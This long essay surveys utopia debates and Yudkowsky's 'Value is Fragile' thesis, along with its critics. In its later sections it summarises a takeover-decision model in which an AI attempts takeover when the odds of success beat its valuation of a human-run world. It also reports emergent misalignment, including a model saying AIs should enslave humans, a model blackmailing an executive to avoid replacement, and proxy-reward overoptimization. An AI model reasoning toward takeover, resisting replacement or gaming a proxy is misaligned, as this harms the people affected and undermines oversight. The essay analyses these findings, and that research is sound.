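At least one person has also lived well with almost no pain. Abdella Habib and colleagues (2019) described a Scottish woman in her sixties with a rare genetic variation who had needed almost no painkillers, even after operations that are usually very painful. She had the lowest possible scores on questionnaires about anxiety and depression. She had also burned and cut herself without feeling it, and had memory lapses. Her case shows that a person can raise a family and hold down a job with very little pain or fear, though one case can't show what would happen to everyone.

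Yudkowsky still leans towards the path of courage. He doesn't know how much of human nature people could delete before the rest collapsed into something much simpler, such as a mind that only maximises pleasure. But he distrusts his own preference, and ends the essay with "I don't know". He has not lived both ways, and he may just be afraid of a world so different from this one, which would be an ironic reason to choose courage. He also wonders what people who had grown up without cancer or slavery would do. They would not think that the world had already changed enough, and might see heartbreak as the next thing to cure.

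### Pearce's gradients of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce, who has no such doubts, argued in *The hedonistic imperative* (1995) that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would eventually end unpleasant experience in all living things. He made the case again in talks published on his website as *The Abolitionist Project* (2007).

Pearce thinks better circumstances can't end suffering while people keep their present hedonic set points, so even a Garden of Eden would contain jealousy, disappointment and despair. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* links this to John Stuart Mill, who asked himself in his twenties whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for succeeded, and realised that he wouldn't. Pearce thinks Mill was right. But Mill recovered, with some help from Wordsworth's poetry and without any change to his genes, so his case is mixed evidence for Pearce's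 view.

Pearce discusses three methods: electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, better drugs and genetic engineering. He rejects the electrodes, at least for now, because uniform bliss would leave people unable to respond to what happens around them and unwilling to raise children. He prefers to raise everyone's normal level of well-being while keeping the ups and downs. His model is the small number of people who are always extremely happy, though happier at some times than others, and who tend to be energetic and productive. Under his proposal, later generations would live on gradients of well-being, and even their bad days would be wonderful, though less so than their good ones.

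Suppose a burning hand feels like −50, an ordinary afternoon like 0 and falling in love like +50. If engineers add 200 to all three, they become 150, 200 and 250. Someone who chooses by the differences would still pull their hand off the stove and still prefer love to an ordinary afternoon. Yudkowsky makes the same point about an ideal decision-maker, whose choices stay the same if a trillion is added to the value of every outcome.

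But people may not be like that. If Weber's law applies to happiness, the same drop would matter less to someone who started much happier. Pearce hopes for well-being "orders of magnitude richer" than today's best moments. If engineers added 10,000 instead of 200, the stove would lower a person from 10,000 to 9,950, a drop of half a per cent, which might not make them move very fast. The engineers would have to widen the gaps as well, and then a large drop might start to feel terrible. Yudkowsky also raises this worry, but says he has never heard of people born without pain finding a shortage of pleasure unbearable.

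Pearce's proposal is also less alien than the word "bliss" suggests. He says people could still prefer Mozart to Beethoven, and could keep states that serve the functions of guilt, anxiety and discontent without feeling horrible. He responds to the idea that suffering builds character by arguing that long periods of misery usually make people helpless, while good moods make them more resilient. This is a strong reply for depression and chronic pain, on which he and Yudkowsky hardly disagree.

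They disagree about milder pain, and grief is the hardest case for Pearce. A woman whose husband dies might feel only a little less wonderful than she did the week before, though she would rather have him back and would act on that preference if she could. Many people would still feel that something was missing from her love for him. Pearce can reply that every love we have known hurt when it ended, so we have come to treat the hurt as part of the love. I find it difficult to say who is right, but people may not all have to make the same choice, and a widow who wanted to grieve could keep the capacity for it.

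The question is also easier for Pearce than for Yudkowsky because Pearce holds that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, so any pain that people could remove needs a very strong justification. Raal interviewed Pearce and played devil's advocate by looking for value in suffering. He had little success, but admitted that he already agreed with Pearce about a great deal.

### Telling better from merely strange

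Yudkowsky also argues that utopias fail because their writers try to make them comforting. In *Eutopia is Scary* he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky is sure that he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The past looks odd to us too, even in a film from 1950, where a man may slap a woman. In the sixteenth century, people burned cats for entertainment. A good future should therefore contain things that would shock us *because* they are better.

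Yudkowsky tried to write a story set in such a place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. For example, he abolished textbooks and made it rude to discuss science in public, as it is rude to give away the end of a film. He never deliberately made the world worse. To his surprise, this world attracted him more than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to sound safe.

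In *Building Weirdtopia* he turned this into an exercise. A utopia and a dystopia both confirm what their author already believed, so he asks writers to also imagine a weirdtopia, which is arguably better than the utopia but goes against the author's instincts. He completes all three only for science and leaves the other weirdtopias for readers to invent. The government weirdtopia in this table came from a reader.

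| | Science | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Utopia | Everybody understands evolution and Newton, and scientists are as famous as rock stars | Nobody may start violence, and people settle public questions by open debate and a vote |
| Dystopia | Science is boring and possibly treasonous | A tyrant or a small clique holds on to power by rigging elections |
| Weirdtopia | People keep science secret, join research groups through frightening initiations, and make great discoveries they can't compare | A lottery picks a new president each year but nobody tells the winner, whose casual remarks become law when the year is over |

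Readers who later discussed *Weirdtopias in science fiction* thought the secret science had much in common with Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem*, in which scholars live apart in something like monasteries.

Yudkowsky warns that most changes make things worse, and that being shocking is no evidence that an idea is right. The exercise produces strange ideas, but he gives no method for finding the good ones. The approval of the people who live in a strange world is not enough to show that it is good. Suppose a society has many yes-or-no customs, and each has a 10% chance of flipping at random every generation. On average, people would share 90% of their parents' customs, 82% of their grandparents' and only about 55% of those from ten generations back. They would see history as steady progress towards their own opinions, although nothing had improved.

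A commenter in *Utopian hope versus reality* made a related objection. A visitor from the past might admire our health, clothes and cheap travel, but the commenter asked whether we could name a single change in our norms that he would approve of. The visitor might feel about us as we would about paperclip maximizers that had inherited the world and kept themselves warm and healthy.

Franklin is a good answer to this, because he changed his own mind. He owned slaves for much of his life, and his newspaper ran advertisements for selling them. After visiting a school for black children in 1763, he wrote that he had formed a higher opinion of their natural abilities. By the end of his life he was president of Pennsylvania's abolition society, and in 1790 he signed its petition to Congress against slavery. He reached the new view by learning something rather than by drifting, and he already believed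 that ability and suffering mattered. A change looks much more like moral improvement if earlier people could have reached it from their own values by learning more, and if those harmed by the old custom are better off without it. The end of cat-burning passes both tests, since people in the sixteenth century knew that cats felt pain.

The world without textbooks does less well. In it, someone who longs to understand the stars but isn't clever enough to rediscover astronomy would never understand them. Yudkowsky came to like the idea, but only after a long time imagining a world he suspected fitted him too well, so his change of heart isn't strong evidence. A reader called Doug suggested, as a compromise, using textbooks the way players use walkthroughs when they get stuck in a video game. Yudkowsky asked what Doug would do with a walkthrough of the rest of his life and instructions to look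 only if he was stuck. Doug replied that he was already stuck, so he would start by looking up what to do about his job and his finances.

### Altruists with nobody to rescue

People who spend their lives helping others might expect a good future to leave them without a purpose, just as novelists might expect it to leave them without plots. People with a purpose in life report being happier, and unhappy people often hear that they should find a cause. In *Higher Purpose*, Yudkowsky says he dislikes this advice because it treats a cause like new curtains to brighten a room. Anyone who adopts a purpose to feel better is still thinking about themselves, and has a reason not to check whether they are doing any good. He thinks a real purpose begins when someone notices a problem in the world, such as a hundred thousand people dying of old age every day, and sets out to do something about it.

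Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would fix every problem that is more important to fix immediately than to leave for people to fix themselves. Altruists would then have no victims left to help. He thinks a decent altruist should be glad, since losing a purpose matters little compared with the death of somebody's child. But altruism is also one of the qualities he wants to preserve, and it would be sad if saving everyone made people care only about themselves.

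He thinks this is a false dilemma, because people could still care about their friends and families, or about truth, art and freedom. They would lose only the problems so urgent that it doesn't matter who solves them. Readers added that kindness doesn't require an emergency. One, who enjoyed serving others, thought he could still do so by singing something simple well enough to give another person a moment's pleasure. Similarly, the father in the discussion of Bostrom's solved world can still do something for his daughter, who wants him to speak at her wedding.

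Yudkowsky says anyone who wants to remember having saved a life should "get your licks in now", because there may come a time when nobody in the civilisation needs help as badly as dozens of people we pass in the street. He admits this isn't the purest motive. A reader thought purity didn't matter much, because a drug can work even if its maker only wants the money. That seems right about the results, but Yudkowsky's complaint still applies to people who never check whether their help worked.

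### Daydreams and what they cost

In "Seduced by Imagination", Yudkowsky warns that vividly imagining a future worth working for can drain people. According to the summary that MinibearRex (2013) reposted, specific pleasant scenarios also make people forget how much they don't know. Yudkowsky adds that the danger is greatest when someone has just suffered a blow, because they most need hope then and the real world compares worst with the imaginary one.

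Some of his readers recognised the feeling. One had grown up absorbed in books, films and games, and was alarmed to find that the characters seemed more real than the people around her. Another reader disagreed and thought concrete pictures would motivate people better than abstract laws of fun.

Some experimental evidence supports Yudkowsky's side. Heather Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen ran four studies of positive fantasies, reported in Chatelaine's *How fantasizing about tomorrow decreases energy today*. In one, people who imagined the coming week going perfectly felt less energetic afterwards and got less done that week than people who let their thoughts wander. Oettingen has also found that people often try harder if they picture a goal and then think about what stands in the way. These studies concern personal goals over days or weeks, and nobody has tested whether reading about a good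 future makes people less likely to work for one. But they suggest that the best use of a utopia is to compare it with the present and ask what is preventing it.

### Later attempts

On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky later described a range of utopias instead of one. The conservative end is today's world with a limited set of changes, which is clearly better but not inspiring. The radical end sounds more perfect but also more frightening. The range describes this trade-off honestly, and it fits Yudkowsky's claim that what comforts us tends to be dull.

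In his essay "Characterising utopia" (2020), Richard Ngo points out that technological optimists mostly imagine happier, cleverer and longer-lived individuals, although most people say that their relationships give their lives meaning. Novels about reorganising society, such as Aldous Huxley's *Island*, have the opposite fault of leaving out what technology could do. Ngo's essay includes other people, whom Yudkowsky also considered essential, but unlike a novel it doesn't have to hold a reader's attention for three hundred pages.

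In 2022 the Future of Life Institute launched a contest that came closer to Yudkowsky's advice about picturing a typical day. The institute asked entrants to build a hopeful world set in 2045 and to write two short stories, each about a day in the life of someone who lives there.

The mathematician and AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has tried fiction more than once, most recently in "The Adventure" (2020). His earlier story "Just another day in utopia" (2011) begins when Ishtar falls asleep beside her lover and wakes up locked in a safe, in a triplane spiralling towards a rebuilt Temple of Solomon. This happens to her often, because she has chosen a life of high excitement, though not the highest on offer. The opening is not dull, since it has difficulty, surprise and plenty of sensation. Ishtar also picked the level herself, which avoids Alicorn's complaint about having her challenges set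 by other people.

Someone had to put Ishtar in the safe, so her danger is a service. The human agents in Banks's Culture are in a similar position, except that Ishtar knows about the arrangement and asked for it. The reader who wanted a quiet life of accounting would presumably choose much less danger. He might be just as happy as Ishtar is in her triplane, but Armstrong would find it harder to write a story about him.

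## What is lost if an AI's values are slightly wrong

In *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009), Yudkowsky discusses futures that hardly anyone would choose. He argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail.

He says this claim relies on more of his posts than any other, about three-quarters of them, and he mostly states the conclusion without repeating the arguments. Put together from the essay and the posts behind it, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

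1. Valuable things come about because something that values them acts to bring them about.
2. Human values come from the particular history of human evolution, so a mind with a different origin will lack them unless somebody puts them there.
3. Human values have several parts, and losing even one of certain parts removes nearly all the worth of a future.
4. So if a mind that lacks human values, or lacks one of those parts, controls the future, the future will be nearly worthless.

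The first premise is too strong. Nobody planned coral reefs, and evolution produced human beings without having a goal. But reefs survive partly because nobody has had another use for the matter in them, and a paperclip maximizer would have one. Almost any large goal requires matter and energy, and so does a future that people would enjoy. A powerful AI would therefore use up the resources such a future needs, unless its goal included what people care about. The premise is plausible for a world in which one agent, or a few, put everything to use.

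People often resist the second premise by saying that a superintelligence would notice that its goal was pointless and change it. Yudkowsky asks what would make it notice, since a paperclip maximizer would judge any change to its goal by how many paperclips would result. Others say that any successful mind would at least develop curiosity and boredom, but as the discussion of boredom showed, that probably holds only while exploring is still useful.

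The third premise gives the essay its title, and Yudkowsky supports it with three imagined minds.

### Minds with one part missing

One hypothetical mind has almost all of human morality but no boredom. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach.

Another mind knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. It also feels that its experiences are endlessly new, when they are not.

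The last mind values everything humans value except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be. An AI whose values left out only the taste of cinnamon would presumably still produce a very good future. The thesis is therefore about a few essential values, and the essay names these three without saying how many others there are.

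The mind without experience is the most convincing case, since even a hedonist would see nothing good in its universe. The other two are more doubtful. Suppose a trillion people each live through the same perfect afternoon again and again, and each time it feels new. Most of us would call this a terrible waste of a galaxy. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that it is worth almost nothing, or is no better than a galaxy of paperclips, and that is much less clear.

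### Whether feelings are enough

Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)" (November 2007), that feelings need to be about something real. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them. He was surprised that this answer surprised Stock.

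The essay is about whether people should value the things that make them happy for more than the happiness they bring. Yudkowsky accepts that happiness is one of the consequences of most good decisions. But showing that all value reduces to happiness would require showing that no other consequence ever matters. For example, when he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he wants to be rid of the pain for its own sake, but he also wants to finish the post.

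Yudkowsky does not think that things have value when nobody is there to appreciate them. A screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a locked room is worth nothing to him. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. He applies the same test to freedom, and would think less of a happy future if someone had secretly arranged it, even if nobody in it ever found out.

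One reader, a hedonist, pointed out that Yudkowsky might refuse the pill because of how his mind works, even though taking it would make his life better. People do sometimes refuse what is good for them. Yudkowsky has to reply that what people want after careful reflection determines what is good for them, the assumption behind all the Fun Theory essays. Another reader saw no reason not to put all of humanity into a blissful simulation if it would keep everyone alive longer.

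When Yudkowsky says that the mind with empty feelings has become "its own experience machine", he is borrowing from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing you were in the tank. Everyone else could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay out to look after them. Nozick thought most people would refuse. They want to do things, not just feel that they are doing them, and they want to be a certain kind of person, which they can't be while floating in a tank. They may also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

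Some of the refusal may come from a preference for whatever life people already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. About half wanted to stay. When he added that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten did.

These answers partly support Yudkowsky, because if only feelings mattered, people would have little reason to leave a pleasant machine. But they also count against the idea that a life without a link to reality is worth nothing. People seem to treat reality as one good thing among several, and to give it up when keeping it would mean losing too much else.

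### Letting the future go its own way

Yudkowsky expects some readers to find his thesis bigoted. He imagines a critic who can picture a galaxy full of agents who are nothing like us but find great value in their own goals. This critic would rather let the future go its own way than bind it to the prejudices of "a pack of four-limbed Squishy Things".

Yudkowsky replies that he has no objection to that galaxy. He would welcome strange beings with pleasures he couldn't share and life stories he couldn't understand, and says this is how the future will look if things go well. But he thinks that without values inherited from humans, the future will instead be dull, and the standard example is a universe full of paperclips.

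The critic is relying on human values without noticing it. Wanting variety, enjoying strangeness and hoping for a future greater than the past are all preferences that some humans have. People make the same mistake when they picture a future without human beings and leave out peanut butter but keep the love of beauty.

He also thinks that leaving old values behind is an improvement only by some standard. Someone can abandon a traditional design to build a better mousetrap, but a heap of wood shavings is not a new kind of mousetrap. He writes, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes," because he thinks the standard by which people could improve on human morality exists only in human brains, and if it disappears, nothing will be left that wants to bring it back.

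The claim that only human brains contain this standard is probably too strong. Yudkowsky himself thinks aliens might have evolved sympathy and boredom, and a galaxy shaped by such aliens could be well worth having. The image of a steering wheel is also slightly misleading, because nobody has ever steered history. It has resulted from millions of people and institutions pursuing different aims, and some of the results have been good. His warning applies to a time when something does control history's course.

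In "The Thing That I Protect", published on 7 February, the day after the last part of "Three Worlds Collide", Yudkowsky corrected the impression that the earlier essay could give on its own, that his main concern is to keep the future human. According to the summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect*, he wants a future that is a lot better than the present. His cause is neither Friendly AI, which he values as a means to that future, nor specifically the preservation of human values. Human values matter to the argument because they are what makes one future better than another.

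### Ten units of pleasure and novelty

A small example shows what the third premise assumes. Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources to divide between pleasure, x, and novelty, y. It values only pleasure, so it puts all 10 units there. How much value this loses depends on how pleasure and novelty combine to make a future worth having. The table shows two ways they could combine.

| Pleasure (x) | Novelty (y) | Worth if it is √(xy) | Worth if it is x + y |
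|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When the AI omits one of the two values, worth falls from 5 to 0 if they multiply, but nothing is lost if they add up, because every split is then equally good. Yudkowsky's thesis requires some human values to multiply, so that none of the others can make up for a missing one. His view that a discovery must be both real and enjoyed combines the two in this way.

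The damage also depends on how far the AI pursues pleasure. If it stopped at 8 units, the future would keep four-fifths of its possible worth even when the values multiply. Most of the loss comes at the end, when the AI gives up the last of the novelty for a little more pleasure.

It is also hard to say which errors are slight. Suppose that worth is √(xy), where x is pleasure and y is novelty. One AI correctly multiplies the two values but gives pleasure nine times the weight of novelty. It maximises x^0.9 × y^0.1, so it gives 9 units to pleasure and 1 to novelty, and the result is worth 3, or 60% of the best possible. Another AI has nearly the right weights, 51% for pleasure and 49% for novelty, but adds the values instead of multiplying them. Each unit of pleasure then scores slightly more than a unit of novelty, so the AI spends everything on pleasure and the result is worth 0, even though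 its weights are closer to correct.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of these features. If the machine keeps improving its score until it settles down, every feature that the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible level, because the machine could score higher by moving any resources that still supported those features.

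Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the person's loss has no limit. Roughly, this happens when no gain in the other features can make up for running one of them down. For example, if worth equals log x + log y, the loss is unlimited because log y falls without limit as novelty, y, approaches zero, while log x can never exceed log 10. The loss is limited if worth equals x + y. As remedies, they suggested stopping the machine from changing the unmentioned features much and letting the person keep revising the objective as results come in.

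The theorem shows that Yudkowsky's worry is coherent. But its setup is dated, because it assumes that a person writes down an incomplete list of goals and a machine pursues that list without limit. Later critics have questioned both assumptions.

### Katja Grace's doubts

In "But exactly how complex and fragile?" (2019), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote that she was not convinced that getting human values a little wrong would destroy the world.

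She noticed that in the usual examples, somebody writes a description of the good and forgets a whole item, such as consciousness, much as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system that has studied millions of faces may have an imperfect idea of a face, but it won't leave out the nostrils. She guessed that an AI that learned human values from examples would make this milder kind of error. In terms of the ten units, it would get the weights somewhat wrong but would be unlikely to leave novelty out.

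Grace also thought the argument assumed that one AI would suddenly take over the world and keep its first set of values forever. If AI instead gains influence gradually, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows. She pointed out that the world already has many agents whose aims don't match broad human values, such as corporations and some politicians, and that law and social pressure keep correcting them. Even if AI did end up in control, its values by then might be close enough to ours to produce a wonderful utopia, though not the best one.

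Yudkowsky's own fiction gives her some support. The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" had badly flawed values, but many readers would have preferred its world to ours.

The replies were mainly about what counts as close. One commenter argued that two sets of values that seem close to a human may be far apart in the way an AI represents the world, and that nobody knows how to measure the distance that matters. Another answered that machine learning is good at learning such measures, as it has been for images. A third suggested finding the picture that a trained classifier rates as the most cat-like of all possible pictures, and checking whether it looks like a cat. If it does, the best future according to a learned set of values might look good to us too. He noted that when researchers had tried this in the simplest way, they got noise.

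Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran a closer test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one language model to stand in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. Then they optimized a chatbot's answers for an imitator's score. At first the original model's scores rose too, but after enough optimization they fell while the imitator's kept rising. The decline began later when the imitator was larger or had more training data.

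This result supports Grace on the quality of learned values, because better learning made the errors less harmful. It also supports Yudkowsky on what happens when a system pushes a nearly right goal too far. However, the judge was only a model, and bad chatbot answers are very different from an empty universe.

A later review of Grace's post argued that fragility is a measure of sensitivity, though both sides were treating it as a single fact about human values. People therefore have to say which part of the system they are changing, by how much, and what happens next. Two people can agree that a certain error would be fatal in an AI that maximises without limit and still disagree about AI if one of them expects many weaker systems that keep each other in check.

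### Whether people are paperclippers to each other

"An even deeper atheism" (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the best general reason he knew for expecting value to be fragile. Suppose a slightly wrong goal usually agrees with the true one in familiar situations. A very powerful optimizer searches a much larger range of possibilities, where the two goals stop agreeing. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong goal may then be no better, by the true one, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless. Carlsmith did not think this argument was airtight, because it doesn't explain when or why the goals stop agreeing.

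But the same reasoning applies to humans. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a universe of one perfect experience repeated forever, or who see nothing wrong with experience machines. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends are paperclip maximizers, because their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering, agree about nearly every decision in ordinary life. But if they could rearrange galaxies, classical utilitarians would fill them with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer them empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree if they defined perfect pleasure slightly differently.

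Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would lead each person to trust nobody else with the future, and then to distrust their own later self, who might change after reading a book. Carlsmith makes clear that neither he nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips.

One way to avoid the conclusion is to say that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended, and Yudkowsky's own method depends on it. Another is to say that small differences in values don't usually matter so much. That seems closer to common sense, since most of us would rather live in a stranger's idea of paradise than in no world at all. But anyone who says this about humans has to explain why it isn't also true of an AI that learned its values from humans.

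In a second essay, "Value fragility and AI takeover" (2024), Carlsmith asked how much the argument for AI risk depends on value fragility. The argument hardly depends on it if an AI could take over the world with almost no effort, since even an AI that would get 99% of what it wanted in a world run by people might still take over for the last 1%. Fragility matters more when a takeover could fail, because then it affects how the AI feels about leaving humans in charge.

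Suppose an AI values a world under its own control at 1, a failed takeover at 0, and a world run by people at h. It does better by attempting a takeover whenever its chance of success is greater than h. If human and AI values are fragile relative to each other, h might be 0.01, and a 2% chance of success would be enough for it to try. If the AI would be fairly happy in a human world, h might be 0.9, and it would try only if it was nearly sure to win. An AI that needed few resources to get most of what it wanted could have an h close to 1. People could raise h by credibly promising to share some of the future with AIs, which Carlsmith suggests as one way to make the relationship less hostile.

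### Good futures that fall far short

Carlsmith worried that humans might ruin the future by each other's standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that humans could ruin most of it by their own standards and never notice.

"No Easy Eutopia" asks how many of the futures humanity might reach would have at least half the value of the best one it could realistically achieve. It imagines a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free, at peace and surrounded by unspoiled nature, with very little animal suffering. Even this future could fall short of that mark. Its inhabitants might own digital minds that deserved better, live nearly identical lives when variety mattered, or have settled on the wrong account of what makes a life go well. None of these mistakes would make them unhappy, so nothing would prompt them to look for the problem.

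Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that just reaches the top thousandth scores about 0.48, while one that just reaches the top quarter scores 0.034, or about 7% as much. A future can do well on most factors and still lose nearly all its value by scoring close to zero on one.

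These numbers depend on multiplying the factors, as they did with the ten units. If the five factors were averaged instead, the future at the edge of the top quarter would score nearly 0.6. The model shows what it would mean for good futures to be rare, but examples are needed to justify multiplying. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person whose life goes well except for severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be far below that of someone without it. On the other hand, friendships and work often make up for poor health, at least in part.

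Moorhouse and MacAskill divide moral views into "fussy" ones, which count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" ones, which count a wide range. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, the right view is very fussy. By their count, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Views that cap value can be less fussy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think most of them are fussy too.

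Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles, which makes their view harder to accept. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, then an even chance of the best future or extinction is better than common-sense utopia for certain. Many people would say that no possible gain justifies a 50% risk of killing everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and it is least obvious here. Somebody who refuses the gamble is using a more easygoing standard, by which common-sense utopia already has most of the value of the best future.

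Their conclusion differs from Yudkowsky's. He says that a future without human values would contain almost nothing of worth, whereas they say that most futures, including many in which humans stay in charge, would contain less than half the value they could. But they agree with him that a good future has to be aimed for. In a follow-up, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, they say a mostly great future is unlikely to come about if nobody is trying to do what is good overall.

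### Knowing what people value and acting on it

When Yudkowsky wrote "Value is Fragile", no machine could hold a sensible conversation about what makes life worth living. Language models can now explain why an endlessly repeated afternoon would be a sad fate for the universe. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" (2023) that this should change people's minds. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had long stressed how hard it would be to write down a function that rates how good each outcome is. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement about as reasonable as an ordinary person's.

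Barnett argued that one part of the problem had turned out much easier than expected, and that people who had thought it hard should be more hopeful. He did not claim that GPT-4 would act on those judgements.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a powerful AI would understand human values. A superintelligence would need to predict people, so it would learn what they want. The difficulty was making it want the same things. Bensinger had made this point in the title of a 2013 post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

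"Value is Fragile" supports Yudkowsky on this point. The minds in it go wrong because of what they pursue, and nothing suggests that the mind without boredom would be unable to describe boredom. But Barnett is partly right, because the essays make human values sound like an immense specification that somebody has to write into a machine line by line. If a model has already learned the concept of a good life from human writing, its makers may be able to point to that concept instead of spelling it out. That would make the job easier, though they would still have to get the model to pursue a good life.

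Later experiments have shown that a model can recognise a moral rule and still break it. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The training had changed how the model behaved, but there is no reason to think it had forgotten what people regard as wrong. In a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of the trials. Several models wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical and did it anyway. The researchers designed the situation to leave few other options, so the 96% figure isn't an estimate of how often models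 would behave like this in ordinary use.

Judging familiar cases is also different from judging extreme ones. A model that learned from human writing should do well where people agree, and most of that writing is about ordinary life. The fragility argument is about choices that nobody has faced, such as how to use a galaxy. People disagree about those choices, so no amount of human text contains the answer.

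Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies less on small errors than "Value is Fragile" did in 2009. They argue that companies grow AIs by training instead of designing them, so nobody chooses what an AI ends up wanting. It acquires drives that produced good behaviour in training, but these lead to different behaviour once it has more options, as the taste for sweetness did in humans. They expect the final goals to be very strange. If they are right, an AI won't come close enough to human values for fragility to matter. The book's argument would still hold if leaving out boredom lost only half the value of the future, but the argument of "Value is Fragile" would not. If training gets AIs nearly right, as Grace hoped, the outcome depends on how much value a near miss would lose.

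John David Pressman, who writes about language models, takes a position between these in "Varieties of Doom" (November 2025). He accepts that somebody could in principle build a paperclip maximizer, but doubts that the first very capable AIs will be like that. Different models trained on data about the same world tend to represent it in similar ways, and he thinks their concepts are closer to ours than Yudkowsky expected. If such AIs killed and replaced humanity, he would call it an atrocity, but his own judgement is that the universe they went on to build would still have perhaps 70% of the value of the one we might have built.

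To decide whether a future without humans would be worth anything, Pressman uses Yudkowsky's description, from an interview, of conscious beings who care about each other and are having fun. He puts the chance that AI successors would be conscious at about 80%, and the chance that there would be many of them, and so somebody to care about, at about 90%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of failure before considering whether the successors would care about each other or enjoy themselves.

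As part of his evidence on the cat-picture test, Pressman cites a 2024 method by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan that makes image classifiers harder to fool. With this method, searching for the ideal picture of something produces a recognisable image instead of noise, which would suggest that learned concepts can withstand strong optimization. However, Jie Zhang and colleagues (2024) soon found attacks that removed most of the method's protection, so the question is still open even for pictures.

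Pressman agrees with Yudkowsky that optimizing too hard is dangerous. If an AI searches deeply enough for the outcome that best matches its goal, it will start to exploit accidental features of how the goal is represented, and a kind disposition learned from human writing may not stop it. He thinks a safe AI would have to measure how much optimization its goal can withstand, stop before the results go wrong, and learn more about what people want before continuing. He knows of no plausible plan for doing this. In the ten-unit example, the AI would have to stop at around eight units of pleasure and ask about the other two, even though by its own measure the last two are worth exactly as much as the first two.

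## Three Worlds Collide, the story of incompatible aliens

Each mind that Yudkowsky imagined in "Value is Fragile" lacks something people care about, such as boredom or experience. The day after he published that essay, he began publishing *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella about aliens who have much more of what people care about. They are intelligent, love one another and care about fairness, yet the humans who meet them can't find a way to live alongside them that everyone would accept. Yudkowsky explains in his introduction that he wrote the story to illustrate some points about "naturalistic metaethics", which asks what moral words mean and what could make moral claims true, without appealing to anything supernatural.

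The story takes place in a future where artificial intelligence never worked, so people still make all the decisions. They have stopped ageing, and they travel between stars along "starlines", which nobody knows how to close. The research ship *Impossible Possible World* leaves the colony of Huygens to investigate a nova, a star that suddenly flares up, and finds an alien ship that has come to look at it too. Akon commands the human ship. Its Confessor, whose hood hides his face, guards the crew's sanity and has sworn never to lead.

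### The Babyeaters

The alien ship sends a huge amount of data, then a message that a crude program translates as "You have not kicked us, therefore you eat babies". The crew understand a day later that this was a compliment.

The aliens are crystalline creatures who may have a hundred children each, of whom only one survives. The adults chase and eat the others. The children can talk, and they run away, protest and scream. Their brains are hard crystal and digest slowly, so a child may go on suffering inside its parent for about a month. Every year the aliens eat about ten children for each adult.

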